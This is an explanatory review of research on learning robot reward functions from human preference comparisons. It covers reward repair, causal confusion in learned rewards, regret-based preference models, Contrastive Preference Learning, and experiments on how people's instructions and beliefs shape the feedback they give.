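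The method did well on four simulated problems: managing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The other methods tested included learning a reward from scratch and the approach of Cao and colleagues. On every problem except traffic, the method beat all of them by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and none of them beat it on any problem after the first round of answers. The repaired policies outperformed the reference policy on every problem, and the method still matched or beat the others when the reference policy was random. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one made training less stable and lowered the returns. But the results average only three training runs, and on the insulin problem, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

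The teacher in all of these experiments was a program that sampled its answers from a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward, which was also used to grade the policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting enough answers from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, so a person comparing two of them would have to weigh thousands of small decisions. The experiments are good evidence that comparisons can restore a consideration missing from a draft reward, such as the political cost of a lockdown, provided the teacher takes it into account consistently. Whether human experts would do so over such long episodes is untested.

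### Grading a robot that people have taught

When researchers also use the proxy reward to evaluate the robot, as Metcalf and colleagues did in their study, the robot can score lower for learning exactly what people taught it.

Suppose a viewer gives a walking robot one point per metre and subtracts 2 points for each hard landing, while the proxy reward counts only the distance. A robot trained on the viewer's answers covers 8 metres with one hard landing, and a robot trained on the proxy covers 10 metres with four. The viewer would score the human-taught robot 6 and the other 2, but the human-taught robot's normalised return on the proxy is only 0.8. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that noisy human labels had reduced the robot's performance by a fifth.

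The comparison also favours the proxy because it scores policies by their proxy return. A human-taught policy can score higher than one trained directly on the proxy only when direct training falls short of the maximum possible return, as it did with Ant. A normalised return below 1 can result from human mistakes, poor learning, or a different idea of good behaviour, and the number alone is not enough to identify the cause.

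Scoring robots by success rate reduces this problem. Cao and colleagues scored the robots in their volunteer study by how often they opened the window, so opening it slowly and gently neither lowered nor raised a robot's score. They report the return for tasks such as walking, which have no clear point of success.

Asking people to judge the trained robots would help show whether a departure from the proxy reward was justified or a mistake. Viewers could watch videos of a human-taught and an oracle-taught robot side by side, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they preferred. If they chose the human-taught robot despite its lower return, the proxy would be at fault. If they chose the oracle-taught robot, the labels or the learning probably went wrong. The viewers should not be the people who gave the training labels, because the test would then favour a robot for matching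 one teacher's taste.

This evaluation would take much less human time than labelling during training. Suppose there are five robots per method, matched into five pairs, with ten video comparisons per pair and 20 viewers for each comparison. At 45 seconds each, enough to watch two 20-second videos and answer, the 1,000 judgements would take 12.5 hours. Human labels for Muslimani and Taylor's simulated comparison would take more than 350 hours. The evaluation would still need repeating whenever the method changed, and five robots per method would remain a small sample however many people watched them.

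Viewers also miss things that instruments detect, such as motor torque, and a short video is unlikely to include a rare fall. A thorough evaluation would report people's choices alongside measurements of success, force and failures.

### Why more comparisons may not recover a missing feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that collecting more answers can fail to correct a reward model that has learned the wrong standard, even when the answers contain no errors. Causal confusion means that a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour instead of the feature that makes it good. They studied simulated tasks in which a robot reached a target, fed a person with a spoon, or scratched an itch on a person's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 computed preferences, then tested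 it on unseen clips and used it to train a robot.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Success of robot trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of robot trained on the task's own reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The bad robots scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, by 277 points to 124 on the feeding task. They had succeeded in maximising the rewards they were given, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain the failures.

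In almost all of the feeding robot's training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward falls as the distance between them grows, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference in their positions, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. When the spoon is 10 centimetres in front, both measures are 10, and moving closer lowers both. They differ only when the spoon goes past the mouth. At 10 centimetres behind, the distance is 10 again but the signed difference is −10, which the model scores higher than reaching the mouth. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

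No number of comparisons between clips filmed from the front could have corrected this, because both measures rank those clips the same way. The dataset's 52,326 pairs also probably come from only 324 episodes, since that is exactly how many pairs 324 episodes can form. Pairing the same episodes in more ways adds answers but no new behaviour.

Features that the reward model cannot observe cause another problem. In a separate test on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model. The robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4% because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The observations were enough for the robot to do the task, but not for the reward model to learn why the teacher preferred some clips.

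The same could happen in the window example. Meta-World describes the scene by the positions of the hand, the gripper and the object at the current and previous time steps. A reward model can calculate speed from these positions, but it has no measurement of force. If viewers keep rejecting clips in which the frame shakes, the model may learn to predict these rejections from speed, and so penalise fast movements that do no harm.

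These experiments used fixed sets of clips, which makes them a harsher test than the usual training loop. There, a robot that moved the spoon behind someone's head would produce clips of that behaviour, and the teacher could reject them. Tien and colleagues accept that asking for new answers during training may fix some of the errors. They consider it an open problem to learn a reward when important features are unobserved.

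### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show which difference between them mattered. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, let the teacher add a short reason in ordinary language. Their example is a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit all the answers by rewarding red. It may then give the wrong box a higher reward when the large box is blue and the small one is red. The reason "because it picks up the large box" would identify size as the feature that matters.

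Their method, ReCouPLe, turns both clips and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. A language model that stays fixed during training produces the embedding $\psi$ of the reason, and a trainable network produces the embedding $\phi$ of the clip. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

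Each part contributes to the clip's reward. Training requires the part aligned with the reason to account for the teacher's choice. One version of the method also penalises any difference between the two clips in the remainder.

A simplified case, in which each box is described by one number for size and one for redness, shows the effect. The large red box is (2, 1) and the small blue box is (1, 0). A model that adds the two numbers scores them 3 and 1, which matches the teacher's answer. With the colours swapped, the large blue box is (2, 0) and the small red box is (1, 1), and the model scores both at 2. If the reason points along the size axis, training shrinks the contribution of redness towards zero. The large box then scores 2 and the small box 1, whichever colour each is. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, none of them labelled "size".

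Hwang and colleagues recommend this strict version when a few recurring reasons explain most preferences. A looser version, which only encourages the stated reason to matter more than everything else, suits tasks where people have many different reasons. They tested the method on simulated tasks that tied colour to size during training and then swapped the colours. They also tested whether reasons learned on three Meta-World tasks carried over to a new one. Compared with baseline methods, ReCouPLe was up to 1.5 times as accurate at predicting preferences when conditions changed, and robots trained with it performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

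Other methods collect the missing information in a more structured way. As Hwang and colleagues describe it, Pragmatic Feature Preferences (Peng and colleagues, 2024) has people say which features of a task matter and then compare the two options on each one. In the window example, a researcher could ask directly about roughness. The answers are easier to use than free-form sentences, but somebody has to define the features beforehand, and any consideration they left out would still be missing. Yang and colleagues (2024) instead learn from comparative remarks such as "move farther from the stove", which indicate what to change as well as which clip was better.

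Free-form reasons remove the need for a list, but they make the learner depend on the explanation as well as the choice. ReCouPLe trains its reward model to attribute each preference to the stated reason. If someone says "it was faster" about a clip they actually liked for its smoothness, the method will strengthen the wrong feature. Even a correct reason helps only if the model's observations contain some trace of what the reason describes. A viewer can explain that the robot pulled the window too hard, but a model that receives only positions must infer the force from the movement.

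## Whether people judge by reward collected or by quality of decisions

Nearly all preference-based robot learning assumes that people compare clips by partial return, the total reward collected during each clip. A person may prefer the lower-scoring clip by mistake, or because the reward function leaves out something they care about. They may also want exactly what the reward function describes, but judge how well the robot acted and how good a position it ended up in, which partial return doesn't measure.

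In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) built a model that assumes people compare clips by regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

### Two ways to score a clip

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return attainable from state $s$. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$ is

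$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\big[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_T)\big]$$

The bracket adds what the robot collected during the clip to the most it can still collect afterwards. Regret is therefore the amount that the robot lost by behaving as it did instead of perfectly. It is zero for a faultless clip and positive for any other. The partial-return model is the usual Bradley-Terry formula, which compares $R(\sigma^1)$ with $R(\sigma^2)$. The regret model has the same form but favours the clip with less regret:

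$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1)]}}$$

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and loses 1 point with each step. Two clips start 8 steps from the goal, so $V^*(s_0)=-8$. The robot takes three steps towards the goal in the first clip and three steps away from it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each clip with probability 0.5. The first clip ends 5 steps from the goal and has a regret of $-8-(-3-5)=0$. The second ends 11 steps away and has a regret of $-8-(-3-11)=6$. With $\beta=1$, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.998.

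The models can also predict opposite preferences for the same pair of clips. For example, Walker might stride along in one clip and start to topple in the last few frames, while in the other it struggles up from the floor. The first clip may collect more reward because the robot is upright for most of it. The second may have less regret because the robot ends in a much better position than it started in.

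If two clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, the models predict the same preference. The starting values cancel and no reward remains to be collected, so the clips can differ only in their summed rewards. Preference-Based Reward Repair, whose simulated teacher compares whole episodes by their return, is closer to this case than methods that use clips of a second or two.

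When luck affects the outcome, the regret formula has to separate a good decision from a good outcome. Knox and colleagues therefore add up $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$ over the steps of the clip, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but also positive regret, because buying the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

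### How people judged a delivery van

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues needed to know people's reward function, so they taught participants one. In the task, a delivery van moves one cell at a time across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Entering an ordinary road cell loses 1 point and entering a brick one loses 2. Some cells also contain a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1. People can easily spot bad driving on this map but struggle to work out the best route from most cells, so it is a fairly hard test for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise the best actions when they see them.

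The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They read instructions that gave the rewards in dollars, then drove the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules. Afterwards, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

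The researchers then predicted these answers from the known rewards, adjusting only the overall scale, which has the same effect as adjusting $\beta$. On answers not used to set the scale, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. These losses correspond to giving the recorded answer a typical probability of 57% under regret and 54% under partial return. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because a "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss under either model.

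A second analysis covered pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the clip in which $V^*$ had risen more, or fallen less, from start to end (rank correlations of at least 0.3). The van's progress therefore influenced people's choices separately from the rewards it collected.

Regret also predicted new participants' choices better than partial return did. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran four experiments on grid tasks without randomness. Each had a control group that learned the task but was not encouraged to follow either model. In all four control groups, choosing the clip with less regret matched more answers (56% to 73%) than choosing the one with the higher partial return (49% to 60%). Ties may exaggerate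 this difference, since many clips in these grids have equal partial returns and a predicted tie cannot match a definite choice.

Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from their participants' answers and checked how well a van would drive under each one. They counted driving as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always gave slightly higher returns. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often.

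The researchers collected an extra batch of comparisons chosen to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the model produced worse driving than random moves. This failure comes from a mathematical weakness in the model that would remain even if people judged exactly as the model assumes.

All of this evidence comes from people who had learned the goal, the costs and the rules before they judged anything. A person watching an unfamiliar robot has to guess how close it is to success and may be wrong about what it can do. The results show that people take prospects into account when they understand them, but do not establish that people judge robots by regret.

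### What perfect answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that answers based on regret contain enough information to recover the best behaviour. Their theorem assumes that every possible pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often in the dataset. It also assumes that the answers come from the regret model, and that the learner fits the same model, can represent any reward function, and computes regret exactly. Under these assumptions, any reward function that best fits the answers has the same optimal policies as the original, though it may be a different function.

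The proof uses the fact that regret has a minimum of zero. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so these are the clips to which no other clip is preferred. Two reward functions that produce the same preferences must agree on which clips these are, and therefore on which actions are optimal in each state. This holds even if the preferences are noisy, provided the clip with less regret is preferred more than half the time.

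Partial return carries no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues give three cases in which it fails:

- **Answers without noise.** Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A teacher who always picks the higher sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both situations, so the answers never reveal which action is better. If the teacher sometimes errs, the frequency of the errors shows how large the differences are.
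- **Tasks that can end early.** Comparisons between clips of equal length leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, and here the zero point affects which behaviour is best. If each step costs 1 point until the robot reaches a goal, adding 2 turns the cost into a gain of 1, and the robot does best by never arriving.
- **Clips one step long.** Single-step clips contain no later rewards, so partial return cannot reveal how much less those rewards should count.

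The second case explains the poor driving in the delivery task, where episodes end at the destination or at a sheep. The extra comparisons included clips that ended early, which show whether continuing is worth more than stopping. The problem arises less often in simulated robotics because researchers commonly run every episode for a fixed time. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may have adopted this practice partly because of the weakness of partial return.

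The theorem applies to ideal data, but regret's advantage also appeared in small simulated datasets. On 100 randomly generated delivery maps, each model produced its own answers and then learned from them. Regret led to near-optimal driving on more maps than partial return did at every dataset size, with and without noise. The comparison shows how useful each kind of answer would be if people gave it, but not which kind they actually give.

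### When software mistakes regret for reward

Suppose that people do judge by regret, while the software assumes partial return, as most software does. The result depends on the advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret model can also be written as

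$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[\sum_{\sigma^1}A^*(s,a)-\sum_{\sigma^2}A^*(s,a)\right]}}$$

This has the same form as the partial-return model, with the advantage in place of the reward. Software that fits a "reward" to such answers will therefore learn the advantage. In the earlier example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the learned one would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

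The mistake is often harmless. Building on later work by Knox and colleagues, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that a reward function equal to the optimal advantage has the same optimal policy as the original reward. Learning from this reward can even be easier, because the robot can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards, without planning ahead. This may be one reason why methods that assume people judge by partial return work even when people judge differently.

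The mistake does matter when the learned function contains errors or when circumstances change. Suppose fitting adds 1.5 to every step, which comparisons between clips of equal length cannot rule out. The robot then gains 1.5 points for a step towards the goal and loses 0.5 for a step away, so it gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the robot will collect more reward by never getting there. If the goal moved, the original reward would still be correct, but the learned one would keep sending the robot to the old location.

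The distinction also affects how researchers should test a reward model. The CRED study, for example, measured how closely learned rewards correlated with the intended ones. A model that learned the advantage could score badly on that test and still produce the right behaviour.

### Learning a policy directly from regret

The regret model is awkward to use in training because $V^*$ depends on the reward function that the software is learning. Each time the estimate of the reward changes, the software has to work out the best possible behaviour and its values again. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ by calculating in advance how much of each reward component (such as coins, brick cells and sheep) a set of policies would collect. For any new estimate, the software could then quickly find the best of these policies and use its value. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum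 of known components, which suits a grid better than a robot arm with cameras.

Contrastive Preference Learning, or CPL, avoids the calculation by learning a policy without learning a reward first. It relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the robot earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In this setting, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it:

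$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into the regret model. The probability that a person prefers a clip then depends only on how likely the policy is to take the actions in it. If $\alpha=1$ and later steps count as much as earlier ones, a clip's score is the product of its action probabilities. For example, if the policy gives the actions in one clip a combined probability of 0.15 and those in another 0.05, the predicted chance of preferring the first is $0.15/(0.15+0.05)$, or 75%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as before and no separate reinforcement learning stage.

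The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the software cannot add a constant to every score as it can with a reward model. But very different policies can still fit a small dataset equally well. Suppose a state offers three actions. People have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, and so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk with a modified loss that favours policies more likely to take the actions in the dataset.

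"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six Meta-World tasks with labels computed from regret. When the policy received the robot's state and the dataset contained one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same kind of data, it did about as well on most tasks as P-IQL, which learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as P-IQL and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

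These tests show that CPL works when the labels follow regret, but not whether people's labels do. Hejna and colleagues also used existing human answers about Walker and Hopper, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset. On one Hopper dataset, CPL scored 109, compared with 89 for P-IQL. On one Walker dataset, it scored only 48, compared with 72. They suggest that the Walker answers may not have followed regret, because a single person gave them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result. They also trained another model on the human answers and used it to label many more pairs for CPL, so the scores depend on more than the choice between regret and partial return.

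### Influencing people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model their software assumes, instead of looking for the model that describes people best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this, mostly with the delivery task. As before, participants learned the reward function first.

The first intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, labelled "score" or "opportunity cost". Nobody told the participants to use these numbers. Researchers can compute them only if they already know the reward function, so the intervention was a test of whether people can be influenced at all.

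The second was training, in which people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised using it to compare clips, and received feedback. The researchers also replaced the usual question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one about the quantity, such as which path had the highest "score so far". The result reflects both the training and the new question. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship task with different rewards.

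The third method changed only the question. It asked one group to choose the path with "better immediate outcomes", which should favour partial return, and another to choose the path that "reflects better decision-making", which should favour regret.

The table shows how often people's answers matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers had tried to influence towards that model.

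| Method | People per group | Matching partial return | Matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| New question only | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All four methods led people to follow partial return more closely. There was less room for improvement with regret because the control groups already followed it fairly often, and people followed it more closely only when they saw the numbers or had trained on the same task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people out. People trained on regret did report more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return, but their average was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7.

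A fifth experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 66% to 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge a clip by its outcome and the van's prospects afterwards. It barely increased agreement with that standard, from 68% to 69%, and by one measure it unexpectedly moved people towards regret.

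Small groups weaken the experiment that changed only the question. Each group had nine people, who together gave about 440 answers, and the statistical tests treated those answers as independent. One person with an unusual approach could account for a ninth of a group's data. The effect of displaying the numbers is much better supported, because it was large and each group had about 40 people.

When people's answers agreed more closely with a preference model, software that assumed the same model usually learned better reward functions. Training people to follow partial return on the delivery task was an exception. Their answers matched the model well, but the learned rewards often led to poor driving because the dataset had too few comparisons that show whether finishing early is good. The results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 such computed comparisons.

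### Whether this shapes the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training people to answer in a particular way leaves their underlying reward function alone and changes only how they turn it into a choice. This is their reply to the concern that such training may defeat the purpose of asking people what they want. They add that every interface influences answers, even one with a supposedly neutral question, and compare collecting preferences to designing a survey.

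The reply is convincing for questions with a clear meaning. Which clip has gone better so far and which clip shows better decisions are different questions, and a person can answer both honestly. The answers can complement each other. In the lottery example, the first answer shows that winning is better than losing, and the second shows that buying a ticket is a mistake. Software can interpret each answer correctly if it is told which question people answered.

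The experiments could not test whether people's own wishes stay the same, because the researchers taught participants a reward function to use in place of their own wishes. The training may also have taught people more about the task. After training on regret, 1 of 11 people failed the checks on understanding and attention, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group and 9 of 19 in the group trained on partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better understanding cannot explain the main effect. If it did, both models should have fitted the same group's answers best. Instead, each model generally had its best fit with the group trained to follow it.

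After training on the delivery task, participants also rated how often they agreed that the path their rule favoured was the better one, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so many of those trained on partial return were giving answers they didn't fully endorse. Those answers are still useful for estimating the reward collected so far, but it would be wrong to treat them as statements of which behaviour people prefer.

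The partial-return question is also harder to answer outside such experiments. Someone teaching a robot to fold a shirt is asked for feedback because there is no written reward, so they have no "score so far" to add up. They can probably still say which attempt was going better.

### Why simulated teachers seldom use regret

A simulated teacher could also judge by regret, but regret is much harder to calculate. Partial return requires only the rewards that the simulator already reports. Regret also requires the best return attainable from each state, including states that a good robot would never enter. On a 10-by-10 grid, a computer can calculate these values almost exactly by going through every cell repeatedly. A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so its states cannot be listed, and researchers have to estimate the values with a neural network trained on the task.

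To produce regret labels for CPL, Hejna and colleagues trained an agent on the Meta-World tasks until it succeeded every time. Its training data included new experience and the imperfect behaviour that the teacher would later judge. To get good labels, they also had to modify the tasks, for instance by making the goal visible to the robot.

Typical experiments already include some of this work, because calculating the normalised return requires a policy trained directly on the proxy reward. But that policy may be far from optimal, and its value estimates may be poor for the clumsy movements that make up the early rounds of questions. Errors in those estimates cause errors in the labels, which undermines the main reason for using a simulated teacher, that the right answer is known. If no algorithm can yet solve a task, researchers can still add up its rewards but have no near-optimal values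 from which to calculate regret.

The usual oracle compares clips by partial return, the reward collected during each clip, so studies that compare people with it count any judgement of the robot's prospects as a disagreement. In Metcalf and colleagues' crowd study, someone who preferred a robot getting up to one about to fall could have been counted as disagreeing with the oracle while wanting exactly what the reward function described. Relabelling the same clips with a regret-based teacher, which judges the quality of the robot's decisions, would show how many of the crowd's disagreements were of this kind. Walker would suit this test because standard algorithms learn its tasks well enough to provide reasonable value estimates.

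## How beliefs about the robot change the feedback people give

A person judging how good a robot's position is at the end of a clip has to guess what the robot will do next. The regret model assumes that people guess correctly and expect perfect behaviour from then on. But people may underrate or overrate the robot, or misunderstand the ground it walks on. If the software assumes that they share its model of the robot and the surroundings, it will treat a mistaken belief as a preference.

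Viewers can be wrong about what a clip shows. Lang and Forré (2025) recount an early example in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Mistakes about what would happen next are harder to spot, because the viewer may have seen everything in the clip correctly.

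### A safe shortcut that looks dangerous

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, earns 10 at its goal and loses 100 if it falls off a ledge. The short route runs along the ledge and takes 4 steps, while the long route takes 8. The ground is dry and the robot never slips, so the short route earns 6 points and the long one 2.

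The teacher's preferences match these numbers exactly, but the teacher believes that the robot has a 10% chance of slipping off the ledge. If we ignore the steps before a fall, the teacher would value the short route at $0.9\times6-0.1\times100=-4.6$ and choose the long one. The teacher would make the same choice at any estimated risk above about 4%.

Software that uses the correct dynamics, in which the robot never slips, cannot explain this answer by the risk of a fall, so it has to change the reward. It could add a penalty of more than 4 points for using the ledge, which would send the robot on needless detours elsewhere. It could also reward each step instead of penalizing it, which would teach the robot to take unnecessary steps. More answers from the same teacher would only strengthen the error. If the software accounted for the teacher's belief, the original reward would predict the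 choice with probability 0.999 (at $\beta=1$) and would not need to change.

### Beliefs about what the robot can do

A teacher may understand the surroundings but misjudge the robot's skill. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a belief-based preference model for this case. It has the same form as the regret model, but replaces the perfect robot with the one that the person imagines:

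$$P_{\text{belief}}(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[\sum_{\sigma^1}\gamma^tA^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\sigma^2}\gamma^tA^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right]}}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy that the person expects the robot to follow. The advantage $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than that policy's usual behaviour in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

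Suppose a car can take an inland road, worth 0 points, or a cliff road with a sharp bend. Steering correctly at the bend earns 10 points and steering wrongly loses 10. A person who imagines a perfect driver prefers the cliff road because they value it at 10. But if the trained car will steer wrongly 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth only $0.4\times10-0.6\times10=-2$, and the person's feedback has taught the car to take the worse road.

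Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that people should not always imagine perfect behaviour. The ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. If a person misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the expected return $J$ of the resulting policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}})\ \ge\ J(\pi^{*}_{\text{post}})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

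where $\pi^{*}_{\text{post}}$ is the policy trained under ideal beliefs. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 2 points, the policy loses at most 20 points. This worst case assumes that the robot spends all its time in the misjudged state. If that state accounted for only 5% of its discounted time, a sharper version of the bound would limit the loss to 1 point.

The proof assumes clips one step long, answers without noise, and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state and follows every preference. It also treats the ideal beliefs as the true values of actions under the best trained policy. The bound explains why mistakes about common situations matter most, but it does not apply to a robot controlled by a neural network, where one wrong answer can change behaviour in many states.

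Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the problem on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. The robot sometimes took a random action, and the simulated teacher had its own assumption about how often. The table gives the trained robot's average return.

| Random actions the teacher assumed | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
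| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the robot that acted randomly 10% of the time, for which the correct assumption gave less than half the return of assuming perfection. Wrongly assuming a perfect robot lowered the return by only 0.4 points when the robot acted randomly 30% of the time and by 1.1 points at 50%, whereas underrating a perfect robot lowered it by 4.4 to 6.2 points. Wrong beliefs can clearly do harm, but these results give little reason to persuade people that a fairly reliable robot is clumsy.

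### Changing what people expect of a car

In the same paper, Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's expectations affect their choices. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. The first watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, the second watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but one drove faster, for instance by overtaking a slow driver, and the other drove more cautiously.

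The analysis covered 46 people per group after attention checks and a few random removals to equalise group sizes. For each person, the researchers averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Without ties, a random person from the crash group would favour more cautious driving than one from the good-driver group about two-thirds of the time. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

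The confidence filter makes the result harder to interpret. The videos may have changed which questions people felt sure about, so the averages may cover different clips in each group. Watching a crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. The language model GPT-4 rated the crash group's written comments as less favourable about the car's safety, which suggests that the group did think less of this particular car. But the researchers did not test whether the people with the lowest opinion of the car also made the most cautious choices.

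### When people believe the ground is slippery

Shaheen and colleagues measured people's beliefs as well as their feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped a character called Elfie plan routes across a grid to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Elfie never carried out the plans, so participants could not learn about the ground by watching her slip or succeed.

The maps showed either grass or ice. Participants then read that the ground was stable and safe everywhere, or that it was extremely slippery near the cliffs. These instructions described the ground without telling people which route to choose. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the cliff edge, and then played three games in random order:

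- **Pairwise preferences.** They chose between two planned routes.
- **Trajectory corrections.** They dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- **Off-switch interventions.** They placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan again from that point.

The researchers scored the feedback by comparing the resulting routes with routes planned for stable and for slippery ground. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the instructions' effect on feedback passed through the measured belief. They calculated this part by multiplying how much the instructions changed the belief ($a$) by how much feedback varied with the belief after controlling for the instructions ($b$). The table shows the effect of reading that the ground was stable, in standard deviations. Negative effects on feedback mean a shift towards routes suited to stable ground.

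| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions' effect on perceived risk ($a$) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Perceived risk's link to feedback ($b$) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect through perceived risk ($a\times b$) | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Remaining effect of instructions | −0.48 | −0.66 |

On each map, the instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation. Perceived risk accounted for a little over half of the shift on grass and a third on ice, and both indirect effects were statistically significant. The rest may have come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted, or from beliefs that a single five-point rating did not measure.

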